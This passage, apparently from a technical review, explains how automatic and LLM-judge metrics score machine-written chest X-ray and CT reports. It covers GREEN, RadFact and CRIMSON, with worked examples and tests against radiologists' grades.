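| RaTEScore | 67.0% |
| CheXbert | 66.6% |
| RadGraph F1 | 46.3% |
| BERTScore | 14.0% |
| BLEU | 11.9% |
| ROUGE-L | 11.7% |

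BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore did far worse than the 50% expected by chance, because a writer can often reverse a sentence's meaning by adding or removing one word, while a paraphrase changes many. Some of the failures may be due to Mixtral, but even RaTEScore was wrong in about a third of cases. RaTEScore also doesn't capture relations between entities, so if a report swaps the locations of an effusion and a nodule, the list of entities and the score can stay the same.

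### A combined score: RadCliQ

RadCliQ combines BLEU, BERTScore, RadGraph F1 and the similarity of the two reports' CheXbert embeddings. *RadEval* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit that collects these scores, describes RadCliQ as a linear model fitted to radiologists' error counts. The score is a weighted sum of the components, and a lower score means a better report. Combining them helps when one component catches an error that another misses. But report B probably scores high on all of them, so its RadCliQ score would also be good.

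Xu and colleagues had radiologists count the errors in 624 reports that three models wrote for 208 examinations. They compared the counts with the scores using Kendall's tau, which measures how similarly two rankings order the same items, on a scale from −1 to 1. A useful score should have a negative tau, because better reports have fewer errors. CheXbert had a tau of −0.50 for omissions. None of the scores, including GREEN, the LLM-based method described earlier, had a statistically significant tau for wrong locations or wrong severities.

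### Rephrased CT reports

A score that measures clinical content should change little when only the wording changes and fall when the facts change. *CTest-Metric* (Sharma, Bejar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight scores for both properties on chest CT reports. Seven report-writing systems, each with a different language model, generated the reports, and another model rephrased them without changing the clinical meaning.

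The scores based on general text similarity (BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore, and METEOR, which also accepts synonyms) fell by between 1% and 49%, depending on the score and the system. Changes in RadGraph F1 ranged from a 42% fall to a 69% rise. These are relative changes, which can be large when the original score is low, but a developer could still mistake such a rise for a better model. GREEN and the label-based score CRG changed least.

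For the second test, the researchers inserted errors into the original reports, mostly by changing the side of a finding or reversing a negation. The table shows how far three of the scores fell below their values for an unaltered report.

| Score | One error | Two errors | Multiple errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GREEN | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| BERTScore | – | – | 0.02 |

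BERTScore changed the least of the eight metrics, perhaps partly because its range is narrow. If the 0.02 is a raw score, rescaling with a baseline of 0.85 would turn it into 0.13, which is still far below the other two. The result for one error matters most for safety, since naming the wrong side even once can harm a patient. With one error, even GREEN fell by only 0.08.

Finally, clinicians rated the 175 reports on which the scores disagreed most. Spearman's correlation with the clinicians' ratings (1 means identical rankings, about 0 means unrelated ones) was 0.70 for GREEN, 0.53 for RadGraph F1 and 0.26 to 0.35 for the four text-similarity scores. It was negative for CRG, which had been among the most stable scores under rephrasing, but a score can be stable because it leaves out most of the report. The correlations might differ for ordinary cases, and Sharma, Bejar and colleagues did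 not independently check the rephrased and altered reports.

### Six hospitals, one style

*ReXamine-Global* (Banerjee, Saenz and colleagues, 2024) tested whether scores depend on the hospital's writing style. The researchers took 40 chest X-ray reports from each of six hospitals, in Australia, Germany, Lebanon, Saudi Arabia, Taiwan and the United States. GPT-4 rewrote each report in the style of MIMIC-CXR, then changed a few lines of the rewrite to introduce errors. The researchers used the resulting 240 faulty reports in place of a model's output, and compared each one with the hospital's original and with the unaltered rewrite. Because the errors are the same in both comparisons, a good metric should give the same score in both.

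Two physicians also counted the errors. The table's two middle columns are averages over the six hospitals, calculated from each hospital's published values. The last column gives the lowest and highest Spearman correlations with the physicians across the hospitals when the original was the reference. Positive values mean agreement. FineRadScore uses GPT-4 to list the lines that need correcting, so lower scores are better, as with RadCliQ.

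| Score | Against the original | Against the rewritten version | Correlation with physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.20 | 0.71 | −0.48 to −0.20 |
| BERTScore | 0.46 | 0.86 | −0.28 to 0.17 |
| CheXbert similarity | 0.65 | 0.79 | −0.06 to 0.45 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.42 | 0.68 | −0.27 to 0.21 |
| RadCliQ (version 1) | 0.52 | −0.61 | −0.25 to 0.19 |
| FineRadScore | 4.3 | 4.1 | 0.34 to 0.60 |

Every score except FineRadScore was significantly better at all six hospitals when the reference had the same style as the faulty report. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect, because GPT-4 had instructions to leave most lines of the rewritten version unchanged, and few real models produce reports that close to the reference. But a bias in this direction is a concern for any hospital whose radiologists write differently from those whose reports trained the model.

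BLEU-2 ranked the reports in roughly the wrong order everywhere. Length may explain this, since a long report gives GPT-4 more places to insert errors and contains more words that can match. One faulty report from Australia described a catheter entering from the wrong side, a drain on the wrong side and a pneumothorax that the original had ruled out. The physician counted six errors, and BLEU-2 was 0.42. Another original was a single sentence about probable bronchitis. Its faulty version had one error but also stated that there were no other abnormalities, and BLEU-2 was 0.09.

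RadGraph F1 failed on smaller differences in wording. One report called the outline of the heart "normal" and the other said it was within the acceptable range, and the two phrasings produced different entities for the same finding.

With only 40 reports per hospital and mostly one physician per report, the individual correlations are imprecise. Santomauro, Gallesio and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Radiology Report Generation*, saw a similar problem in reports from an actual model. Each of their two radiologists found no errors in 29 of 47 reports, but BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore values varied widely among reports with few errors.

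### What overlap scores are good for

Overlap scores are quick to compute and repeatable. CheXbert can label 190,460 impressions in about 18 minutes on one graphics card, and the same version gives the same result each time. This makes the scores useful for regression tests, in which a developer reruns a fixed set of cases after every change to the software. If RadGraph F1 suddenly halves, something has probably broken, perhaps only the formatting, and someone should read the reports. A stable score is much weaker evidence that nothing has broken.

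Overlap scores also allow comparison with older models that have no other published results. *ReXrank* (2024), a public leaderboard for chest X-ray reports, uses BLEU-2, BERTScore, RadGraph F1, RaTEScore and RadCliQ, among others. Such comparisons require the same test set and the same version of each score. Xu and colleagues calculated three variants of RadGraph F1 for the same reports from a model called CheXagent and got 0.27, 0.25 and 0.18. Rankings also depend on which score is used. Among six models tested on those cases, CheXagent came first on RadGraph F1 and last on BERTScore.

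A high score may only mean that the model has learned the local template. *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* withdraws an earlier claim that its system wrote clinically coherent impressions, partly for this reason. The system had a higher BERTScore than a much larger model, but the paper now attributes this to shared template text. The system also invented physical measurements, although its input gave sizes only in pixels.

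High average scores can also come from easy cases. Suppose 80% of the references in a test set read "No acute cardiopulmonary process". A program that wrote this sentence for every patient would get an average ROUGE-1 of at least 0.80 and miss every disease. Scoring with CheXbert would reveal the failure, because the program's recall for every abnormality would be zero. But a model that described every effusion correctly except for its side would still get a perfect CheXbert score.

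## Setting up a language model as the judge

A language model can recognise that "pleural fluid" and "pleural effusion" mean the same thing and that "left" and "right" do not. Many evaluators therefore use one to compare generated reports with references. Usually a program puts both reports into a fixed prompt, sends it to the model and extracts the result from the reply. This LLM judge isn't given the image, so it has to treat the reference as correct, as the overlap scores do.

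The judge can give an overall score, choose between two reports, count errors, assess each sentence, or answer a set of questions about each report. These formats can rank the same reports differently even when the judge makes no mistakes.

### Overall scores and choices between two reports

*Leveraging Professional Radiologists’ Expertise to Enhance LLMs’ Evaluation for Radiology Reports* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an early grader in which GPT-4 scored each report from 0 to 5 and explained the score. The model first matched sentences between the two reports being compared. It gave a sentence 1 if the meaning was the same, 0.5 if partly the same, −1 if the two reports contradicted each other, and 0 if there was nothing to compare. A radiologist helped write the instructions, and the prompt included five worked examples.

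These rules are ambiguous in some important cases. In report B from the earlier example, "moderate left pleural effusion" could get 0.5 because the condition and amount are right, or −1 because the side is wrong. The sentence scores also varied slightly from run to run, so Zhu and colleagues averaged three runs. The overall scores came closer to the human grades when a trained statistical model calculated them from the sentence scores, instead of GPT-4 assigning them.

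VERT, a newer method, goes back to asking the judge for a score directly. Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation across Modalities*, took a prompt that asks for a list of errors and added a request for an overall accuracy score between 0.00 and 1.00. The judge lists the errors first, then chooses a score that seems to fit them. They also tried adding a formula or a five-band scoring guide to the prompt, but in most of their tests the resulting scores agreed less well with radiologists than VERT's did.

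A direct score lets the model account for how serious each error is. But no fixed rule connects the errors to the score, so two reports with the same errors can get different scores, and nobody can recalculate either score by hand.

A pairwise judge instead chooses the better of two generated reports. In *GREEN*, Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 a reference report and two generated ones, and told it to focus on clinical accuracy and ignore length and style. GPT-4 had to compare the two generated reports before calling the first better than, worse than or equal to the second. It matched the radiologists' choice in only 23% of cases, compared with 68% when the researchers scored each report from GPT-4's error counts. Ties may explain part of the difference. The researchers kept only cases in which both radiologists preferred the same report, so an answer of "equal" always counted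 as wrong.

### Counting errors

The method that performed better in that comparison was GREEN. Its judge first explains how the reports differ, then counts the errors in the six categories described earlier, with separate counts for clinically significant and insignificant errors. It also lists the matched findings, meaning those on which the two reports agree. A program reads these counts from the reply and calculates

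GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + significant errors).

The score is 0 if a report has no matched findings, and insignificant errors do not affect it. Report B has two matched findings, the calcification and the absence of a pneumothorax, and one significant location error, so it scores 2 / (2 + 1), or 0.67. Report C has three matched findings and one false finding, so it scores 0.75. Report A has one matched finding, so it scores 1 if the judge considers its omissions insignificant and 0.5 if the judge considers one of them significant.

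Normal findings count as matches, which can hide a serious error. If report B and its reference also ruled out five other conditions, B would score 7/8, or 0.875, even though it still places the fluid on the wrong side.

The list of errors is often more useful to a developer than the score. Ostmeier and colleagues group similar error explanations from a whole test set and pick a typical one for each error category. In their sample summary, the typical false finding is a small right pleural effusion. A developer could then check whether the training data contained too many such effusions.

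*FineRadScore* (Huang, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024) counts corrections instead, asking the judge for the smallest set of line changes that would make the generated report match the content of the reference. Each change deletes, replaces or inserts a line. The judge labels each change as not actionable, actionable but not urgent, urgent, emergent, or an invalid comparison with an earlier scan, and adds the type of error and a comment. Report B needs one replaced line and report C one deleted line.

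The number of changes indicates how long a radiologist would take to edit the draft, and the severity labels indicate the danger to the patient. But the number of changes also depends on how the judge divides the text. A judge could correct Report A by inserting two lines, or one line that mentions both the calcification and the absence of a pneumothorax. When a radiologist deleted a line and inserted another, GPT-4 often replaced the line in one step, which can produce the same final text with a different count.

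### Checking sentences and asking questions

*MAIRA-2* (Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues, 2024) introduced a report-writing model of the same name and RadFact, an evaluation method based on entailment rather than a list of error types. A text entails a sentence if the sentence must be true whenever the text is true. For example, "There is persistent consolidation in the left lung base" entails "Left basilar consolidation is present". The reverse does not hold, because the second sentence contains no information about earlier scans.

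The judge receives one sentence from the generated report together with the whole reference, and decides whether the reference entails the sentence. Logical precision is the share of generated sentences that the reference entails. The judge then checks each reference sentence against the whole generated report in the same way, and the share entailed is the logical recall. For reports A, B and C, precision is 1, 2/3 and 3/4. Recall is 1/3, 2/3 and 1, the same as in the earlier calculation that counted all statements equally.

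RadFact has no fixed error categories, so it can catch mistakes that an error list leaves out, such as a mention of a side-view X-ray that nobody took. If a model also draws boxes around its findings on the image, RadFact can check whether they overlap enough with the boxes in the reference. But every sentence counts equally, so omitting a harmless calcification lowers the score as much as omitting a pneumothorax.

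RadFact also does not distinguish statements that contradict the reference from statements that the reference does not address. The sentence about left-sided fluid in report B and the one about a nodule in report C both fail. On the MIMIC-CXR test set, 52.9% of MAIRA-2's sentences passed, but some of the other 47.1% may have been correct details that the radiologist did not mention.

ICARE compares a generated report with its reference using multiple-choice questions. In *Clinically Grounded Agent-based Report Evaluation*, Dua, Kwon and colleagues (2025) use two copies of the language model Llama 3.1, which they call agents. One is given only the reference and the other only the generated report. Each agent writes four-option questions about its own report, and then both answer all the questions, each from the report it was given. ICARE measures how often their answers agree, separately for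 the questions from each report.

Many of the questions were too easy. Llama answered between 66% and 77% of them correctly without seeing any report, perhaps because "no" is usually the right answer to a question about a rare disease. Dua and colleagues therefore kept only the questions that the model answered correctly with the report and incorrectly without it, which left about 9 to 13 of the 40 questions per report.

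In the example, a question about the side of the effusion would reveal the error in report B. A question about the nodule's location would reveal the extra finding in report C, because the agent with the reference has no information about a nodule. However, an agent guessing among four options will still agree with the other agent about a quarter of the time. With ten questions, one changed answer moves the agreement by 10 percentage points, so ICARE is better suited to comparing models over many reports than to grading a single one.

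Dua and colleagues call agreement on the reference's questions "precision" and agreement on the generated report's questions "recall", the reverse of the usual convention. A model with many omissions would therefore have low "precision" in their paper but low recall in RadFact.

### What the prompt should contain

The prompt must include both reports and identify which is the reference. It should also give the patient's age and the indication (the reason for the examination), because the importance of an omission from the generated report depends on both. GREEN's prompt doesn't include the age or the indication.

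The judge also needs a definition of each error. Like human raters, it needs a rule for whether reporting fluid on the wrong side counts as one error or two.

Severity rules should be specific enough for another person to apply. GREEN's judge has to identify clinically significant errors, but its prompt doesn't define significance. The prompt for CRIMSON, the scoring method by Baharoon and colleagues, sets limits for measurements. A difference is significant if it exceeds 2 mm for nodules smaller than 6 mm, or 4 mm for larger ones. Reporting a 5 mm nodule as 8 mm is therefore significant, but reporting an 8 mm nodule as 11 mm is not. Confusing "small" with "large" is also significant, while confusing "small" with "tiny" is negligible.

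The instructions must also be consistent. In GREEN's prompt, Ostmeier and colleagues instruct the judge to count false and missing findings, but later to evaluate only findings that appear in both reports. Taken literally, the second instruction would rule out both kinds of error. Their published sample reply still has entries for both, so GPT-4 did not apply the instruction that strictly, but another model might.

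Finally, the prompt has to specify a format that a program can read. GREEN requires the complete list of categories even if there are no errors. FineRadScore requires JSON, a standard format for structured data, and repeats the request up to five times if the reply is not valid. The order of the reply can also matter, as Bannur and colleagues got better results when the judge quoted its evidence before giving the verdict.

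Worked examples in the prompt often help. Huang, Banerjee and colleagues include five corrected reports in theirs because it consistently did worse without examples. But Bologna and colleagues found that examples from one data set improved VERT on both that data set and a second one, while randomly chosen examples from the second improved it only on the second. Evaluators should therefore test their examples on reports like those they plan to grade. The prompt's exact wording seems to matter less, since three rewritten versions of VERT's prompt changed its Kendall's tau with expert grades by at most 0.012.

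### How CRIMSON calculates a score

CRIMSON, published in March 2026, combines many of these elements. The judge, GPT-5.2, extracts only the abnormal findings from each report. It then assigns each finding a weight that accounts for the patient's age and indication when they are available.

| Class | Weight | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 1 | Tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air builds up pressure in the chest |
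| Actionable, not urgent | 0.5 | Nodule, moderate pleural effusion |
| Not actionable | 0.25 | Extra rib in the neck, correctly placed tube |
| Expected or benign | 0 | Aortic calcification at age 75, worn spine |

Next, the judge matches the findings in the two reports and counts the unmatched ones as false or missing. For each match, it looks for eight kinds of attribute error: location, severity, shape or appearance, measurement, certainty, interpreting too little, interpreting too much, and change over time. A significant attribute error has a penalty of 0.5, and a negligible one has none.

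The calculation starts with the credit for each match. If a finding has weight w and its attribute penalties add up to E, its credit is w × w / (w + E). A finding with no errors earns its full weight. The score is then

(total credit − total weight of false findings) / total weight of the reference's findings.

The formula does not subtract missing findings, but they earn no credit and their weight remains in the denominator.

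In the example, the moderate effusion weighs 0.5 and the calcification 0, because the patient is 75. The reference's total weight is therefore 0.5.

- **Report A** describes the effusion correctly and earns a credit of 0.5. Its score is 0.5 / 0.5 = 1, and leaving out the calcification costs nothing.
- **Report B** has the effusion on the wrong side, which is a significant attribute error. Its credit is 0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.25, so its score is 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5.
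- **Report C** earns the full credit of 0.5, but its nodule is not in the reference and counts as a false finding with a weight of 0.5. Its score is (0.5 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.

If the nodule is real, C's score is wrong. A corrected reference would have a total weight of 1, and C would score 1. Report A would fall to 0.5 and report B to 0.25. The original reference would score 0.5 against the corrected one.

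If the result is negative, CRIMSON replaces it with −A / (1 + A), where A is the weight of the false findings minus the credit. This keeps every score above −1. For example, if a judge treated the effusion in report B as two separate findings, B would earn no credit and have a false finding with a weight of 0.5. Its score would be −0.5 / 1.5, or −0.33, instead of 0.5. When the reference contains no findings with any weight, a report without false findings scores 1, and one with a false nodule scores −0.33.

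Baharoon and colleagues chose zero to represent a template for a normal X-ray, which radiologists often use as a starting point. A positive score is supposed to mean that the draft is more useful than the template, and a negative score is supposed to mean that it would take more work to correct than the template. But the weights measure severity rather than the effort of making corrections. Report C scores no better than the template, although a radiologist who knew there was no nodule could correct it by deleting one sentence. The template would still need a description of the effusion.

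The dangerous report B scores higher than C because Baharoon and colleagues give partial credit to a draft that mentions the right abnormality but gets a detail wrong. They reason that the mention can draw the radiologist's attention to the abnormality. This is reasonable if the radiologist looks at the image carefully before signing, but a score of 0.5 seems too generous if they overlook the mistake.

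The fixed penalty of 0.5 can also give a more dangerous error a higher score. Suppose the only abnormality is a tension pneumothorax, which has a weight of 1, and the draft puts it on the wrong side. The credit is 1 × 1 / (1 + 0.5), so the draft scores 0.67. An effusion on the wrong side scores only 0.5, although the pneumothorax error could be fatal. Evaluators should therefore list wrong-side errors separately instead of relying on CRIMSON to give them enough weight.

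The next table compares the three methods that use a formula. It assumes that the judge makes no mistakes and that GREEN's judge treats the omissions in report A as insignificant. RadFact's F1 combines its precision and recall.

| Report | GREEN | RadFact F1 | CRIMSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct, in other words) | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| B (fluid on the wrong side) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| C (additional nodule) | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0 |

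Each method ranks the reports differently. RadFact ranks the correct paraphrase last because the paraphrase leaves out two sentences that the clinician does not need. GREEN ranks the report with the wrong side last, and CRIMSON ranks the one with the additional nodule last. These differences come from what each method counts and how it weights those items, so a more capable judge would not remove them. CRIMSON's choices are the closest to clinical practice, but its rules and limits apply only to chest X-rays, so using it for brain MRI would require new ones.

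### Small judges that run inside the hospital

The strongest language models usually run on their developers' servers. According to Ostmeier and colleagues, hospitals typically have to remove identifying details and get approval from a review board before sending patient data to such a service. A hospital that runs the judge on its own computers does not have to send reports elsewhere. It can also keep the same version for years, whereas a company may change or withdraw its model. In one test, Baharoon and colleagues averaged five runs of CRIMSON because the online service's replies varied.

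The judge can be a general-purpose open model. Bannur and colleagues ran RadFact with Llama 3 on a single machine with four GPUs. It took 17 seconds per report, compared with 27 for GPT-4, and judged entailment correctly in 92.0% of cases, compared with 93.2%, a difference they call negligible. Each report needs six or seven verdicts, so if errors are independent, Llama 3 gets every verdict right in only 56% to 61% of reports and GPT-4 in 61% to 66%. Both models are therefore better suited to producing an average over many reports than a reliable list of errors for each one.

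Another option is distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. For GREEN, Ostmeier and colleagues assembled 100,000 pairs of chest X-ray reports. They made the pairs in five ways, so that the small model would see many kinds of error:

- They matched reports at random.
- They removed and shuffled sentences.
- They had a model write a report from the X-ray.
- They paired each report with a very similar one.
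- They changed details such as the location or severity of a finding.

GPT-4 then listed the errors in every pair, and the researchers trained several small models on its answers. The one they chose has 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and can run on one graphics processor. It takes about 4 seconds per report, or about 1 second when it processes four at a time, while GPT-4 took up to 22 seconds. On new chest X-ray pairs, GPT-4 found about three significant errors per pair, and the small model's count differed from GPT-4's by 0.7 on average.

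Baharoon and colleagues did the same for CRIMSON. They trained MedGemma, one of the report-writing models in the Seoul study, on GPT-5's annotations of 140,000 pairs of reports. The trained model agreed with radiologists on severity only slightly less often than GPT-5.2 did.

A distilled judge also learns the larger model's mistakes, so close agreement between the two is not evidence that either is right. The distilled judge may also fail outside its training data. When Ostmeier and colleagues tested their chest X-ray judge on 15 pairs of abdominal CT reports, its count of significant errors was off by an average of 5.3, and the reports averaged 9.2 such errors. Training on 50,000 more pairs from other types of scan reduced the average miscount to 3.1, which is still large.

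A hospital with its own expert grades could train a judge on those instead. Bologna and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3-30B on about 1,500 reports that experts had scored. It graded 444 reports in 36 seconds, while Claude Opus 4.6 took 22 minutes. However, the trained judge returns only a number and no explanation, and it agreed with experts much less well on a second data set. It would suit a hospital that grades many reports like those the judge was trained on, as long as someone regularly checks a sample.

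### Grades from 0 to 10 for qualities such as "professionalism"

Some developers of report-writing models use a much simpler judge. *EviAgent* (Qi, Bu and colleagues, 2026) uses the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V3.2 to grade chest X-ray reports from 0 to 10 on accuracy, localisation, professionalism and clinical admissibility. It defines professionalism as the use of standard radiological terms, and admissibility as whether a report could be used clinically without major changes.

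| Model that wrote the reports | Accuracy | Professionalism | Admissibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| EviAgent | 6.04 | 8.70 | 6.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.74 | 9.06 | 6.48 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 3.51 | 8.59 | 4.40 |
| HuatuoGPT-V | 2.20 | 7.33 | 3.17 |

On MIMIC-CXR, all four models got high grades for professionalism, including HuatuoGPT-V, which got only 2.20 for accuracy. As in the Seoul study, where some reports were clear but inaccurate, good style did not mean that a report was correct.

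The accuracy grades are more relevant but hard to interpret. Qi and colleagues do not define how many errors, or which ones, separate a 5 from a 6. A grade of 3.51 could mean that Claude often missed serious diseases, or that it left out catheters and old fractures. With GREEN or CRIMSON, a radiologist can check each error the judge lists and reject any that are mistaken, which is not possible when the judge gives only a grade.

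*GEMA-Score* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combines both approaches. Several LLM agents check the diagnosis, location, severity and uncertainty of the findings, and another grades completeness, readability and terminology and explains its grades. Evaluators should publish a separate score for each quality, as with human ratings.

Small differences between bare grades are especially hard to interpret. Qi and colleagues also tried different language models as the planner, the part of EviAgent that decides which image-analysis tools to use. On a mixture of reports and questions about X-rays, the average quality grade was 6.95 with GPT-5.1 and 6.89 with the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B. They treat the two as nearly equal, but the difference of 0.06 could come from random variation in the grades, or from one case in a hundred losing six points because of a missed pneumothorax.

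## Testing the judge against radiologists

An LLM judge is useful only if it ranks reports much as radiologists would. To test this, an evaluator runs the judge on generated reports that radiologists have already graded, without showing it the grades, and measures how closely the two rankings match. The evaluator also measures how well the radiologists agree with each other, because noise in their grades limits how closely any judge can match them.

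### Kendall's tau

Most of these tests use Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings one pair of items at a time. A pair is concordant if both rankings rank the same item higher and discordant if they don't. Without ties, tau is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the total number of pairs.

Reports A, B and C from the earlier example form three pairs. Suppose a CT has shown no nodule. A radiologist ranks A, the correct paraphrase, first, C, with its false nodule, second, and B last because it puts the fluid on the wrong side.

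- **GREEN** scored A at 1, C at 0.75 and B at 0.67. All three pairs are concordant, so tau is 3/3 = 1.
- **CRIMSON** scored A at 1, B at 0.5 and C at 0. It reverses B and C, so tau is (2 − 1) / 3 = 0.33.
- **RadFact's F1** was 0.86 for C, 0.67 for B and 0.50 for A. It agrees with the radiologist only that C is better than B, so tau is (1 − 2) / 3 = −0.33.

If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + tau) / 2. A tau of 0.7 therefore means that 85% of pairs are in the same order, and a tau of 0.2 means that 60% are. Guessing would get 50%.

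Radiologists often count errors instead of ranking reports, which produces ties. In the example, A has no significant errors and B and C have one each. Tau-b leaves tied pairs out of the numerator and divides by the square root of the number of untied pairs in the first ranking times the number in the second. GREEN and CRIMSON then both get 2 / √(2 × 3), or 0.82. They rank B and C in opposite orders, but error counts can't show which order is right.

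A good judge's tau with error counts is negative, but many papers drop the minus sign for convenience, which can hide that a metric gives higher scores to reports with more errors. On the 624 reports that Xu and colleagues collected, CheXbert's tau with the number of significant errors was +0.07, meaning that reports with higher scores had slightly more errors. The choice of coefficient also matters, because a Pearson or Spearman correlation of 0.7 can correspond to a tau of about 0.5, according to *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation*, the study by Bologna and colleagues that introduced VERT.

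### Five sets of graded reports

| Test set | Reports to grade | Graders | What they recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReXVal | 200, for 50 chest X-ray studies | Six radiologists | Errors in six categories |
| RadEval's expert set | 624, for 208 chest X-ray studies | Board-certified radiologists | Errors in seven categories |
| RaTE-Eval | 1,856, from nine types of imaging and 22 body regions | Experts | A score from 0 to 5 |
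| RadJudge | 30 cases with several chest X-ray reports each | Three cardiothoracic radiologists | The correct order |
| RadPref | 200, for 100 chest X-ray cases | Three cardiothoracic radiologists | A score from 1 to 5 and a list of errors |

The graders for ReXVal and for RadEval's expert set separated clinically significant errors from insignificant ones. Both sets use the six error categories that GREEN later adopted, and RadEval adds one for garbled language. RadEval's candidates are model-written drafts, with findings sections for 148 of the studies and impressions for the other 60. Bologna and colleagues used only the 148 studies with findings sections. They also used the 444 RaTE-Eval reports reserved for testing.

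Baharoon and colleagues created RadJudge and RadPref to test CRIMSON. Each RadPref case has a reference report and two candidates. The candidates are MedGemma drafts, reports about other patients, or references edited by a language model. A score of 1 means the candidate is completely wrong or dangerous, and 5 means it is clinically equivalent to the reference.

In all these sets, the radiologists judged reports against a reference report, so the tests measure whether a judge compares two texts as a radiologist would. If the reference overlooked a real nodule, the radiologists and the judge would both mark report C's mention of it as an error, and the test would count this as agreement.

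### Why ReXVal flatters most scores

Developers have relied on ReXVal more than on any other set, but Schwartz and colleagues point out that its 200 candidates are real reports about other patients, not generated ones. ReXVal includes them because they scored highly against the reference on one of four overlap metrics. A report about the wrong patient is well written and consistent, and its errors are that other patient's diseases. A model given the right X-ray can make a different kind of error, such as misjudging the size of an effusion.

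The second problem arises when researchers pool all 200 reports into one ranking. Longer reports describe more abnormalities, so they contain more statements that can be wrong. Report length alone correlates with the number of errors at a tau of 0.546. A score can therefore seem to agree with radiologists when it mostly separates patients with complicated reports from patients with simple ones.

Schwartz and colleagues avoided this by comparing only reports on the same X-ray. The next table shows their results beside the pooled values that *RadReason* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists for the same scores. The two columns are not perfectly comparable, because Schwartz and colleagues counted only false findings and omissions.

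| Score | Tau, all reports pooled | Tau, same X-ray only |
|---|---|---|
| GREEN | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| RadFact | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| BERTScore | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.35 | −0.09 |

ROUGE-L does reasonably well in the first column but no better than chance in the second. The LLM judges drop too, but they stay further above chance. The second column matters more to a developer who wants to know which of two models writes better reports, since both models will describe the same patients. The pooled figure in the first column is relevant to a hospital that wants to find the riskiest drafts of the day, although sorting them by length might work nearly as well.

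Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ReEvalMed*, add a third criticism, that the six radiologists did not agree well. Li and colleagues averaged the correlation between radiologists' error counts over all pairs of radiologists. For significant omissions the averages were between 0.41 and 0.45, depending on which overlap score had selected the reports. For significant location errors they were between 0.23 and 0.42, and for several kinds of insignificant error they were near zero. The radiologists also recorded no reasons, so nobody can find out why one considered an error significant and another did not. Li and colleagues conclude that a high correlation with these counts is not enough to show that a score is reliable.

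The conclusion is right, but the low correlations are a smaller problem than they seem, because researchers usually compare a score with the average of all six radiologists' ratings. If the radiologists' mistakes are independent and any two radiologists' ratings correlate at 0.43, the average of six would correlate with the average of another six at 6 × 0.43 / (1 + 5 × 0.43), or about 0.82. The averages for common errors are therefore fairly stable, but results for a single radiologist or a rare category are much less reliable.

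The same arithmetic helps interpret the claim that a judge has reached the level of agreement between experts. *RadMatch*, the program that pairs findings and grades the differences, reached this level on ReXVal with Gemma 4 31B, an open model that runs on consumer graphics cards. A judge could score higher still, because both experts' ratings contain errors. If two radiologists correlate at 0.43, a perfect judge would correlate with each of them at √0.43, or about 0.66. A judge at the experts' level is therefore roughly as good as one more radiologist, which is still a strong result for a program.

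### CRIMSON's good and bad results

On ReXVal, Baharoon and colleagues reported a tau of 0.61 to 0.71 between CRIMSON's scores and the number of significant errors. They calculated it separately for the four groups of candidates, each with one report per study.

| Candidates selected by | CRIMSON | GREEN | GREEN's error count |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXbert | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| BERTScore | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
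| RadGraph | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| BLEU | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

CRIMSON does better than GREEN in two groups and worse in the other two. With only 50 reports per group, the 95% confidence intervals extend about 0.1 to 0.2 to either side, which is too wide to tell which score is better. GREEN's plain error count does better than both scores in every group, as expected, since the radiologists' grades are also error counts. When Baharoon and colleagues weighted each error in CRIMSON's count by its severity, that count did best in most groups, with a tau of 0.77 to 0.80.

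The gap between the metrics is much wider on RadJudge, where CRIMSON ordered the reports correctly in all 30 cases, GREEN in 10 and ROUGE-L in 2. The cases cover ten topics, three cases each, and several topics correspond to rules that Baharoon and colleagues had built into CRIMSON. For example, three cases depend on the patient's age or the reason for the examination, which GREEN's prompt leaves out, and GREEN failed all three. Another three test whether a score ignores normal findings, as CRIMSON does by design. Passing all 30 is good evidence that CRIMSON applies its rules as intended, but it says little about how well CRIMSON scores ordinary drafts, where such situations may be rare.

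On RadPref, CRIMSON agreed with the radiologists' preferences better than any other score Baharoon and colleagues tested, and nearly as well as the radiologists agreed with each other.

Bologna and colleagues then tested CRIMSON and four other methods on RadEval's expert set and RaTE-Eval. They ran each method with three language models, except RadFact, whose software worked only with OpenAI's models. The table gives the absolute value of tau for GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in that order.

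| Method | RadEval | RaTE-Eval |
|---|---|---|
| CRIMSON | 0.26 / 0.26 / 0.20 | 0.22 / 0.27 / 0.30 |
| FineRadScore | 0.17 / 0.38 / 0.23 | 0.14 / 0.21 / 0.20 |
| RadFact | 0.30 / – / – | 0.31 / – / – |
| GREEN | 0.33 / 0.32 / 0.29 | 0.42 / 0.34 / 0.43 |
| VERT | 0.37 / 0.34 / 0.33 | 0.45 / 0.43 / 0.45 |
| GREEN's error count | 0.56 / 0.51 / 0.51 | 0.20 / 0.19 / 0.25 |

CRIMSON falls well behind GREEN here. VERT, the paper's own method, is the most consistent score, though FineRadScore beat it once. FineRadScore had also looked strong on ReXVal, with a published tau of 0.74.

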